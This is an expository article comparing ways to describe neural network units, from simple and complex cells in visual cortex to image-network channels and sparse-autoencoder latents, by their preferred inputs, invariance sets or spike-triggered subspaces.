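# Describing a neural network feature by its invariances or by its preferred input

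## Preferred inputs, invariances and the example of the complex cell

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many small elements, each of which becomes more or less active depending on the input. Neuroscientists have long tried to work out what a single element responds to, such as a vertical edge or a face. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained AI models work, ask the same question about the elements of their models, partly in the hope of spotting unsafe behaviour. Either group can describe an element by the single input that activates it most, or by the whole range of inputs that activate it about equally. These descriptions can differ a great deal, as two cell types that physiologists reported in the early 1960s illustrate.

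### A unit as a function

A unit here is either a nerve cell or a number inside a computer program. We can treat it as a function f that takes an input x and returns one number, f(x), called the unit's activation. For a cell in the visual system, x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and f(x) is roughly how fast the cell fires. A feature is the property of the input that people take the unit to signal. It is therefore an interpretation of f, and people disagree about how to arrive at it.

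The preferred input is the input that gives the unit its highest activation under some stated constraint. If the constraint is that x, as a vector, has a fixed length r, then

x* = arg max f(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = r.

Without a constraint on the input, raising its brightness may increase the activation without limit, in which case there is no maximum. In *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) fix the input's length, r. They note that physiologists sometimes fix the contrast instead, which can change the answer, because a striped pattern can then spread across the whole screen without dimming, whereas at fixed length it dims as it spreads. The value of r can also matter. In the units Berkes and Wiskott studied, which add a linear response to a quadratic one, the linear part determines the preferred input when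 r is small, and the quadratic part does when r is large. They usually set r to the average length of the inputs.

An invariance is a change of input, T, that leaves the activation the same or nearly so: f(T(x)) ≈ f(x). Collecting all the inputs that give exactly the same activation c yields a level set,

L(c) = {x : f(x) = c}.

Level sets are enormous. For an image of N pixels a level set typically has N − 1 dimensions, and most of its members look nothing like one another, or like anything at all. Every unit is therefore invariant to a great many things, most of them of no interest. For this reason researchers usually look near the top of the range, at the near-peak set, which contains every permitted input whose activation reaches at least a fraction p of the maximum:

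N(p) = {x : ‖x‖ = r and f(x) ≥ p · f(x*)}.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, set p to 85%. Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, study much the same object, which they call an "invariance manifold". They acknowledge that one could also study invariances at lower activations, but choose the peak because it shows which stimuli a neuron is most selective for.

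### Simple and complex cells

The central term in the older vocabulary of visual neuroscience is the receptive field, which strictly means the part of the retina, or of the visual scene, where light can influence a cell's firing. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that people often also use the term for the cell's preferred stimulus. This looser usage is convenient, but it makes the preferred input the description of the cell without any argument for that choice.

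In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) showed anaesthetized cats patterns of light and recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They classed 233 of 303 cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has side-by-side excitatory and inhibitory regions separated by straight boundaries. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions, so a map of the regions can be used to predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell will respond to a spot of any shape. The response depends on both the orientation and the position of the stimulus. For a typical cell, turning a slit of light by more than 5 to 10 degrees greatly reduced or abolished the response.

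The other 70 cells could not be mapped this way, and Hubel and Wiesel called them complex. These cells often did not respond to small spots of light, but they responded well to a bar or edge at the right orientation almost anywhere in the receptive field. One cell responded to a vertical edge across a region about 16 degrees of visual angle long. It fired when the light came on if one side of the edge was bright, and when the light went off if the other side was. Hubel and Wiesel found it striking that complex cells, which they believed were a stage later in processing, were in one sense less selective than the cells that presumably feed them. The exact proportions of simple and complex cells are uncertain, because they studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that closer study might have shown some of these to be complex.

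To state the difference precisely one needs a standard stimulus, and the usual choice is the Gabor patch: a few blurred parallel stripes, light and dark, that fade into grey towards the edges. Dayan and Abbott (2000), in *Theoretical Neuroscience*, give it as a bell curve multiplied by a wave. Leaving out a scale factor, the brightness at horizontal position u and vertical position v, relative to the grey background, is

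G(u, v) = exp(−u²/2σ₁² − v²/2σ₂²) · cos(ku − φ).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ set the size of the patch, k sets how closely the stripes are packed, and φ is the phase. Changing the phase slides the stripes sideways without moving the patch. A change of 90 degrees moves them by a quarter of a cycle, and a change of 180 degrees swaps light and dark.

A Gabor function also describes the receptive field of a simple cell fairly well, so one can model the cell as a single filter with a cut-off at zero:

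f(x) = max(0, a · x).

The filter a is a Gabor pattern, and a · x means multiplying the filter and the image pixel by pixel and adding up the results. Among images x of a fixed length, the one that maximizes this sum is a copy of the filter. The preferred input of a simple cell is therefore in effect a picture of how the cell works, which largely explains why the preferred input became a popular summary.

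For the complex cell the textbook account is the energy model, which Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, developed to explain how people see movement. It has two filters, identical except that their phases differ by 90 degrees, and it squares and adds their outputs:

f(x) = (a · x)² + (b · x)².

Now show this model a Gabor patch that matches the filters in everything but phase. Because cos(ku − φ) = cos φ cos ku + sin φ sin ku, a patch with contrast A and phase φ is just a mixture of the two filter patterns, x = A(cos φ · a + sin φ · b). Suppose, as is very nearly true when the patch holds several stripes, that a and b are at right angles as vectors and have the same length s. Then a · x = As² cos φ and b · x = As² sin φ, so

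f(x) = A²s⁴(cos² φ + sin² φ) = A²s⁴.

The activation depends on contrast but not on phase. Doubling A quadruples the activation, and Adelson and Bergen stress that a weak response may mean only that the stimulus was faint. At fixed contrast, the model responds equally to every phase, light-on-dark or dark-on-light, so it has no single preferred input. The images that produce the maximum response form a ring, each turning smoothly into the next as the stripes slide. Models of this type remain in use. The model in *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells* (Lindeberg, 2025) squares and sums the outputs of model simple cells, and then also sums over nearby positions.

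### One Gabor patch for both

A perfect tie between all phases is a product of the mathematics and is unlikely in tissue, or in anything else that learned its filters from data. Berkes and Wiskott trained quadratic units on image sequences made from natural scenes and found one that behaves much like a complex cell. The two patterns that most excite its quadratic part are Gabor-like and 90 degrees apart in phase, with strengths of 6.56 and 6.54. Because these strengths differ slightly, a sufficiently careful search for the maximum would favor the stronger pattern.

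The gap is wider in the model that Hubel and Wiesel themselves proposed. They suggested that a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least some of them. As a formula,

f(x) = w₁ max(0, a₁ · x) + w₂ max(0, a₂ · x) + … ,

where the filters differ in phase and the weights w say how much each simple cell contributes. With eight simple cells, equal weights and phases exactly 45 degrees apart, the total never drops below 92% of its maximum as the phase of the stimulus changes, and it has eight equal peaks. Irregular weights and spacings, which any real cell would have, break the tie and leave one phase slightly ahead of the rest.

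Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, based their argument on this pooled model. Their version has a unique maximum, but its activation stays above 80% of that maximum at every phase. When they searched for the best image six times from random starting points, four of the runs ended at the same Gabor patch, the one at the global peak. With the ideal energy model, repeated searches might have found different phases and so revealed the invariance. Here the search returns a single Gabor patch, as it does for a simple cell. Someone who saw only the two pictures could not tell which cell was which, although indifference to phase is what mainly distinguishes the complex cell.

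The near-peak set distinguishes the simple cell from the complex cell. At a threshold of 80% of maximum activation, the simple cell's set includes matching patches whose phase is within about 37 degrees of the best one, while the complex cell's set includes matching patches of every phase. The simple cell's range depends on the scale used to measure activation as well as on the cell itself. *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (Rust, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005) presents the standard simple-cell model with a squared output. Squaring doesn't change the preferred input, but it narrows the range from about 37 degrees to about 27.

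The single Gabor patch is still a useful description of the complex cell, because it shows the right orientation and stripe width in one picture. The set is easy to report here only because researchers already knew to vary phase. As Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) observe, physiologists found phase invariance by presenting carefully chosen stimuli, a method that depends on the experimenter's intuition or luck. Real cells also don't all fit the two textbook types. When Bashiri and colleagues grouped 100 well-predicted V1 neurons from two macaques by their invariances, the two largest groups matched simple and complex cells, but smaller groups matched neither. Rust and colleagues cite earlier work that places many of the two types' response properties on a continuum.

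### Units in software

The same problem arises for artificial neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a simple nonlinear function, often the same cut-off at zero as in the simple-cell formula. A neuron in the first layer of an image-recognition network may be little more complex than a simple cell. Neurons in deeper layers take the outputs of other neurons as inputs, so their responses can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the original image.

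Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide another kind of unit, mostly in work on language models. At each step, a language model stores its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, h, whose individual entries often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild h from a large stock of components while using only a few at a time. Each component has an activation, called its latent, which in the basic design is max(0, w · h + c) for some learned weights w and constant c. This formula has the same form as that of a simple cell. But people want to describe the latent in terms of the text the model reads, and many layers of computation lie between the text and h, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the latent behaves like a simple cell with respect to the text.

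Digital twins connect the biological and artificial cases. A digital twin is a network trained to predict how recorded neurons will respond to arbitrary images, so that researchers can run thousands of trials on a computer that would be impractical with an animal. Ding and colleagues showed mice 5,100 natural images and trained networks to predict the responses of V1 neurons. Across 33,714 neurons, the median noise-corrected correlation between predicted and measured responses to new images was 0.71. The twins in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) share one image-processing network among many neurons and give each neuron its own small readout. The team kept only neurons whose predicted and average measured responses correlated above 0.4, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 but 52% of those in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. Any invariance that researchers find in a twin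 is first a property of the twin, and *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) notes that such methods are limited by how faithfully the twin reproduces the neuron's responses.

### Four views of a good description

Researchers have described units in four main ways. The first is by the preferred input, a single image or text that they usually find by activation maximization (a search by optimization). The second is by a small subspace, meaning the few directions in input space that affect the unit at all, such as a and b in the energy model. Physiologists estimate these directions from the stimuli that come just before a cell's spikes. The third is by the set of inputs that activate the unit equally, which is the ring of phases in the energy model and can be less regular in other units. One way to map this set is to search for inputs that strongly activate the unit but differ from each other.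 The fourth is by how the network's output changes when the unit's activation changes.

The first three nearly coincide for a simple cell but differ for a complex cell, so it matters how many real units resemble the complex cell, and how closely. It also matters whether anyone can find the full set for a unit with thousands of input dimensions and then describe it in words. Language models add a further difficulty because their input is text, which has no obvious parameter like phase to vary. If people rely on a feature to warn them of unsafe behaviour, the inputs their description leaves out may be the ones that matter.

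## The view that the preferred input is the right summary

People who describe a unit by its preferred input claim that someone who can look at only a few inputs will learn most from those that activate the unit most strongly. They can accept that the unit also responds to other inputs. Physiologists have long studied neurons by looking for their preferred inputs, and in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) present the same search in artificial networks as an extension of that method.

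Part of the case is practical. A computer can find a preferred image quickly. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports 23 to 28 seconds for one popular method. A person can take in the image at a glance, and anyone can test it by feeding it to the network and measuring the unit's response.

Strong activations also give clearer evidence of what a feature detects than weak ones do. Suppose the simple cell's filter a and the images shown to it all have length 1. An image that activates the cell at 95% of its maximum is then 0.95 times the filter plus a remainder of length 0.31 that doesn't affect the response. At 20% of the maximum, the remainder has length 0.98, so almost everything in the image is irrelevant to the cell. The pattern shared by images at that level would be faint and hard to find. Recorded neurons also fire partly at random, which obscures a weak response more than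 a strong one. Researchers often apply the same reasoning to sparse-autoencoder latents, whose weak activations can be hard to interpret.

This argument doesn't show that one image is enough. A complex cell responds strongly to images with many different phases, all equally free of clutter. Supporters of the view answer that one can show several preferred inputs.

### How activation maximization works

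Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization for neural networks in 2009. The search starts from an image x of random noise. The computer works out the gradient ∇f(x), which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves the whole image a small step η in that direction and rescales it to the permitted length r:

x ← x + η ∇f(x), then x ← r · x / ‖x‖.

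These two operations repeat until the activation stops rising. For a simple cell, the gradient is just the filter a, provided that the starting noise activates the cell. Each step adds a little of the filter and the rescaling shrinks the noise, so the image ends up as a copy of the filter. For deeper units, the gradient changes as the image changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the method works for any network whose gradients one can compute, but that in general it finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change improves.

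Some researchers penalize long images instead of fixing the length. *SALVE* (2025), which applies the method to sparse-autoencoder latents, in effect maximizes

f(x) − λ‖x‖² − μ TV(x),

where TV(x), the total variation, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties.

The second penalty is needed because limiting the length is not enough. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimized images without further constraints and got noise and fine repetitive patterns that the network responded to strongly. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and nothing keeps the search within that part. Olah and colleagues relate the patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a network even though a person would see nothing in them to justify its response. They say they don't fully understand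 the problem, but they trace part of it to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

The remedies all push the search back towards natural images. Penalizing or blurring fine detail removes noise, but it also removes real edges. Disturbing the image at random before each step allows only patterns that survive small changes to build up. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. They also described the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, scaled so that the search did not favor fine detail. MACO, a method from 2023, goes further by fixing the strength of each frequency at the value typical of real images and searching only over phases.

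The strongest remedy is a learned prior, such as a second network, called a generator, trained to produce realistic images. The search then runs over the generator's inputs, so every candidate looks fairly natural. Olah and colleagues point out that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this dependence exactly. Maximizing f(x) − λR(x), where R is any such penalty, amounts to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about what images are like. They add that in high dimensions, the most probable point can be quite unlike a typical one. For example, if one draws 10,000 numbers from a standard bell curve, the most probable list is all zeros,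 but nearly every list drawn lies at a distance close to 100 from it. A preferred image can be extreme in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues propose drawing samples from p(x) · exp(βf(x)) instead, where p is the distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly to favour high activation.

### Optimized images and dataset examples

A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, which guarantees natural images. Olah and colleagues favor optimizing an image instead, mainly because it separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. If a unit responds to beaks, its top photographs will probably also contain grass and branches, and the photographs alone don't reveal whether these matter. An optimized image should contain grass only if grass raises the activation, though Görgün and colleagues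 find that irrelevant features turn up in optimized images too. Optimization is also more flexible, since it can search for an image that activates two units at once, which a fixed collection may not contain.

Photographs can show different kinds of input that activate a unit, and also what activates it only moderately, while a basic search returns one extreme. To get variety from optimization, Olah and colleagues produced several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one unit, the basic search gave something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes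 and cars, which Olah and colleagues took as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong elements to describe.

The added term pushes the images to differ, which can itself put unrelated details, such as eyes, into them. It also changes the view's claim, because the summary is now several optima instead of a single preferred input. These optima are a sample from the near-peak set, and the method does not guarantee that the sample covers the set.

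### Experiments with living neurons

In 2019 three groups tested synthesized images on the neurons they were meant to excite. Edgar Walker and colleagues modeled neurons in mouse V1, used the models to compute each neuron's preferred image, and showed the images to the same mice. The images drove their target neurons better than control images did, and many contained corners or checkerboard textures that a Gabor patch lacks. Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network model of macaque V4 to design images that made neurons fire faster than natural photographs had. Carlos Ponce and colleagues used an image generator to evolve images over many rounds, without a model of the neuron. They recorded from cells in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area, and used the cells' firing to select images for the next round.

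These experiments are called closed-loop because recordings from an animal determine the images it is then shown. They are good evidence that a preferred input can be more than an artefact of a model. However, a high firing rate does not rule out that very different images would drive the cell equally well, or that other features suppress it.

More recently, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the same technique to a model of whole brain regions, optimizing images for a network that predicts brain-scan responses. The images showed increasingly complex patterns from V1 to V4 and face-like features for a region known to respond to faces. But the face region's predicted response to its optimized images was about four times its predicted response to a photograph of a face, so the method recovered the right category with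 an image that is far from a typical member of it.

### Whether the images help people predict a unit

If a preferred input is a good summary, someone who has seen it should be able to guess how the unit will respond to other inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception V1, an image-recognition network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The units were channels, which are sets of artificial neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. Each participant saw reference images for a unit, either photographs or images optimized by the method of Olah and colleagues, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more.

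In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized references and 92% with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of references and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, which most closely matches the view in its pure form, accuracy fell to 65% for optimized images and 73% for photographs.

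An optimized image does carry information about the unit, but one image carries rather little. The test images were photographs, which may seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how units behave on natural inputs. They also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two test images from opposite extremes of the unit's range.

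*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 online participants. With photographs as references, participants were around 80% accurate for every network. They were less accurate with optimized images wherever the two were compared, even for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, although such training should make the visualizations cleaner.

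For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. They left the references unchanged. Accuracy dropped almost to chance with optimized images as references. It also fell sharply with photographs as references, which matters more here because it means the weakness isn't confined to synthetic images. The examples that activate a unit most strongly, whether real or optimized, seem to be a poor guide to inputs that activate it slightly less.

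Newer methods produce clearer pictures, but the main studies of them asked people to rate or name the images, not to predict responses. Görgün and colleagues adjust an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those from a set of real photographs, instead of maximizing the feature's activation. ResNet50, a standard network, assigned only 21% of conventional visualizations of its classes to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of the new images. When 58 people described images in their own words, their descriptions of the new images were also closer in meaning to the correct class.

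Zhou and colleagues had four people rate images for 100 features on a scale from 1 to 4, according to how clearly the images shared a concept. Images from MACO scored 1.92 and images from the team's own sampling method scored 2.92, at similar activations. Four raters is a small sample, and a clear concept may not be the correct one. The team also warns that favouring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to.

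### Describing neurons in words

A description in words might carry over to new inputs better than a picture does. *Letting the neural code speak*, from May 2026, tests such descriptions on digital twins of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, the team scaled 1.2 million photographs to have the same vector length within the receptive field, so that high contrast alone could not give a photograph a high rank. They then ran the photographs through the twin and kept the 15 most and the 15 least activating. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each of these and condensed the captions into a short description of what excites the neuron. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, it also described what suppresses them. One V4 neuron, for example, apparently responds to a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like shape.

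The team checked a description by having an image generator draw new pictures from it and measuring the twin's response. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled each picture to find the most extreme response, because language models are poor at specifying position and size. As a control, they ran the same search on random photographs. The table shows the share of neurons whose best picture reached a given percentile of the responses to natural photographs.

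| Area and target | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between the columns shows that the words carry information about what drives the twin. The team has not yet shown the pictures to the animals. They acknowledge that the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin were all trained on similar kinds of photographs, so the results may not hold for other kinds of images.

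Even within the twin, the check tests only whether pictures that fit the description activate the neuron, not whether pictures that don't fit it fail to. Suppose the neuron were a complex cell and the description read "a vertical edge, bright on the left". Pictures generated from that description would activate the cell strongly, so the description would pass, although an edge that is bright on the right would work just as well. The language model was prompted to list properties that can vary without affecting the response, but the check doesn't test those lists separately. For the eye-like neuron, the team found that the generated pictures did not fully reflect its invariance to background colour.

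### Whether the images reflect ordinary processing

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to feature visualization, the usual name for activation maximization with natural-looking results. The paper argues that an image can activate a unit strongly by a route through the network that ordinary images never take. The team first showed that this is possible by altering networks so that the visualizations showed unrelated pictures while behaviour on ordinary photographs barely changed.

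They then looked for the same problem in an unaltered Inception V1. They took units in its last layer, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat", and compared the activations that photographs and the units' visualizations caused in every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. In many of the layers before that rise, the activations for cat photographs were no more similar to those for cat visualizations than to those for pizza photographs.

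Some difference in how the early layers respond is harmless, since a cat can be drawn in many textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that layers thought to detect parts of objects should still respond alike. The test covers only the output units of one network and one visualization method, so it doesn't show how units in the middle of a network behave.

Their theoretical result is more general. Suppose that someone knows the inputs at which f is highest and lowest, and its value at both, and wants to predict f(x) for some other x. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. For any network f and any method, there is another network f′ with the same two extremes for which the prediction is wrong, on some input, by at least

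½ (f′max − f′min).

Knowing a feature's extremes puts almost no constraint on its values in between. It doesn't even guarantee that we can tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum for a given input x.

The proof also rules out a guarantee for linear functions of several inputs, which seems odd because the preferred input of a simple cell is a picture of its filter. The results differ because Geirhos and colleagues let each pixel vary separately between 0 and 1. The image that maximizes a · x therefore has every pixel fully on where its weight is positive and fully off where it is negative, which shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. If the length of the image vector is fixed instead, the preferred input is a scaled copy of a, and its activation gives the scale. Together they determine the whole function, but only if we already know that the unit is linear.

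Defenders of the preferred input can reply that the theorem rules out only a guarantee, because it concerns the worst case. Trained units may be much easier to predict from their preferred inputs than the functions in the proof. Participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues predicted responses well above chance, at least for extreme images. Olah and colleagues, who advocate the method, wrote in 2017 that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues still consider it useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but they advise against using it to confirm those hypotheses and recommend combining it with dataset examples.

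Better methods might also pass their test. The images of Görgün and colleagues would probably score higher, because the procedure directly matches activations in intermediate layers. But those images depend on reference photographs, which for a unit inside the network are the ones that already activate it most. The images therefore lose much of the independence from a dataset that was the original reason for optimizing an image.

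## The view that a small subspace is the right summary: spike-triggered average and covariance

A search for a cell's preferred input ends at a single point in image space and reveals little about the rest of it. Physiologists can instead show the cell a long run of random images and compare the ones that came just before its spikes with all the images shown. The comparison can reveal which directions in image space affect the cell, where a direction is a pattern that one can add to an image in any amount. If only a few directions matter, people who hold the subspace view think the best description of the cell is those directions and the rule by which the cell combines them.

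Such a description covers every input. Suppose that only two patterns, a and b, affect a unit. Then

f(x + z) = f(x)

for every image x and every z at right angles to both patterns. With 256 pixels, this one line describes 254 dimensions of exact invariance. What remains is a function of two numbers, a · x and b · x, which one can plot as a map. The preferred input is the highest point on the map that the length constraint allows, and the contours join inputs that activate the unit equally. The view therefore promises both the preferred input and the invariances, provided that the unit really does ignore almost everything.

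### The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model

The linear-nonlinear-Poisson (LNP) model turns this assumption into a formula. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, describe it as three steps. The stimulus x is a list of numbers that usually covers several recent frames as well as several pixels, so 8 pixels over 6 time steps make 48 dimensions. The linear step multiplies x by each of m filters and adds up the results, which leaves m numbers. The nonlinear step combines these into a firing rate,

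f(x) = F(k₁ · x, k₂ · x, … , kₘ · x).

In the Poisson step, the cell fires at random at that rate, whatever it did a moment earlier.

The function F can have almost any shape. The simple-cell model has one filter and a cut-off at zero. The energy model has two filters, and F squares their outputs and adds them. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, call the space that the filters span the relevant subspace, and everything at right angles to it the irrelevant subspace. The analysis tries to separate these two subspaces.

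The Poisson step is only approximate, because a real neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike. *What causes a neuron to spike?* treats this interaction between spikes as the main difficulty in interpreting the results, and Schwartz and colleagues note that simulations of more realistic neurons yield some spurious filters. Artificial units avoid this problem because they don't spike, so one weights each input by the activation it causes.

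### From random images to filters

The experimenter draws every pixel of every frame independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and, in suitable units, variance 1. The stimuli form a round cloud in a space with as many dimensions as x. The n stimuli that came just before spikes form a smaller cloud inside it, and the experimenter looks for differences between the two clouds.

The simplest difference is a shift of the centre. The spike-triggered average (STA) measures it:

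A = (1/n) Σ x⁽ⁱ⁾,

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stimulus before spike i. If the cell ignores the stimuli, positive and negative values cancel and A is close to zero. If the cell has one filter and a cut-off at zero, the stimuli before its spikes tend to resemble the filter, so A points along it. With several filters, A is a mixture of them.

The STA fails for the energy model because an image and its negative excite the model equally and so cancel in the average. *Computation in a single neuron* notes more generally that the STA of a unit with one filter is proportional to that filter, but the constant of proportionality can be zero if the response is symmetrical.

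The spread of the cloud can still change when its centre does not. The spike-triggered covariance (STC) is the matrix

C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (x⁽ⁱ⁾ − A)(x⁽ⁱ⁾ − A)ᵀ,

whose entries record how each pair of pixels varies together in the stimuli before spikes. The variance of these stimuli along any direction u of length 1 is uᵀCu. The eigenvectors of C are a set of directions at right angles to one another, starting with the one along which the variance is greatest and ending with the one along which it is smallest. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

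A direction that doesn't affect the cell keeps its original variance of 1. An eigenvalue above 1 means that spikes tend to follow stimuli with a large amount of the pattern, positive or negative, so researchers call the filter excitatory. An eigenvalue below 1 means that large amounts of the pattern tend to prevent spikes. For example, if the rate falls off as exp(−x₃²/2), the variance along x₃ drops to one half. Schwartz and colleagues remove the component along the STA from every stimulus before this step, so that the filters STC finds are at right angles to the STA.

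With a limited number of spikes, the eigenvalues scatter around 1 even for a cell whose spikes don't depend on the stimuli. To estimate this scatter, Schwartz and colleagues shift the whole spike train by a random amount of time, which keeps the pattern of intervals between spikes but breaks their relationship to the stimuli. They repeat the analysis on 1,000 shifted trains and record the range of the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue from the unshifted train falls outside the 95% range, they accept its direction as a filter, remove that direction from the stimuli and repeat the test until no eigenvalue falls outside the range.

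The last step is to estimate F. For one or two filters, researchers can sort the filter outputs into bins and, in each bin, divide the number of stimuli that preceded spikes by the total number of stimuli. The ratio is proportional to the firing rate. But with ten bins per filter, two filters need 100 bins and eight need 100 million, so for cells with many filters researchers have to assume something about the shape of F.

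### A unit that the method recovers and one that it misses

Suppose that a unit's rate is x₁² + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the outputs of two filters at right angles, and that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. This is the energy model again, so the STA is zero. To get the variance of the stimuli before spikes, we weight every stimulus by its rate. For a bell curve with variance 1 the average of x² is 1 and the average of x⁴ is 3, so along x₁ the variance is

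E[x₁²(x₁² + x₂²)] / E[x₁² + x₂²] = (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

The same holds along x₂. Along any other direction, such as x₃, it is

E[x₃²(x₁² + x₂²)] / E[x₁² + x₂²] = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

Two of the eigenvalues are therefore 2 and the rest are 1, and the two larger ones identify the plane. A map of the rate within the plane shows circular contours, which are the ring of phases of the complex cell. The near-peak set contains the images of a fixed length that reach at least 85% of the maximum. These are exactly the images with at least 85% of their squared length in the plane.

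Now take a unit with the rate

1 + sign(x₁) sign(x₂) sign(x₃),

where sign is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The rate is 2 if none or two of the three numbers are negative and 0 otherwise, so the unit is highly selective. But the values of any two of the three numbers don't help at all to predict whether the unit will fire. Since a mean involves one coordinate at a time and a covariance involves two, the stimuli before spikes have exactly the same mean and covariance as the noise. The STA is zero, every eigenvalue is 1, and no amount of data will reveal that the unit responds to anything.

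If we drop the third factor, the covariance shows the structure again, with eigenvalues of about 1.64 and 0.36 along the two diagonals of the plane. The STA and covariance miss dependence that appears only when three or more filters are considered together. With Gaussian noise, the STA is proportional to the average gradient of f over all the noise images. When the STA is zero, the difference between C and the original covariance is proportional to the average curvature. Slopes that point in opposite directions cancel in this averaging, whereas activation maximization follows the gradient from one image to the next.

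Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that F may change neither the mean nor the variance, but say that most known response functions of real neurons change at least one. That observation doesn't cover artificial networks, which can learn functions like the three-way product. One can also use measures from information theory to look for any difference between the two clouds, but this gives up the simple calculation that makes STA and STC attractive.

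### More filters than the textbook models

In 2002 Jon Touryan and colleagues applied a related method to complex cells in the cat's primary visual cortex. According to Rust and colleagues, most of these cells had two excitatory filters and none had suppressive ones, as the energy model predicts.

Rust and colleagues got a different result from 59 cells in macaque V1, 18 simple and 41 complex. They showed each cell rows of black and white bars at its preferred orientation, chose each bar's colour at random every 10 milliseconds, and analyzed the 16 frames before each spike. The standard model gives a simple cell one filter, but every simple cell they recorded had one to three more excitatory filters. Many complex cells had more than two excitatory filters. One complex cell had a weak STA, seven excitatory filters and seven suppressive ones. In total, 41 of the 59 cells had suppressive filters.

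Rust and colleagues found that a strong suppressive signal reduced the response to the strongest excitation by 63% on average. The suppression acted mainly by dividing the response rather than subtracting from it. In cells that prefer one direction of motion, the suppressive filters mostly matched motion in the opposite direction.

A preferred input can't convey this information. If a unit responds to x₁² / (1 + x₂²), its best stimulus of a given length contains none of the pattern x₂, so it is the same as the best stimulus for a unit without suppression. Searching for the input that lowers the activation most would not necessarily reveal the suppression either, since the response is zero whenever x₁ is zero.

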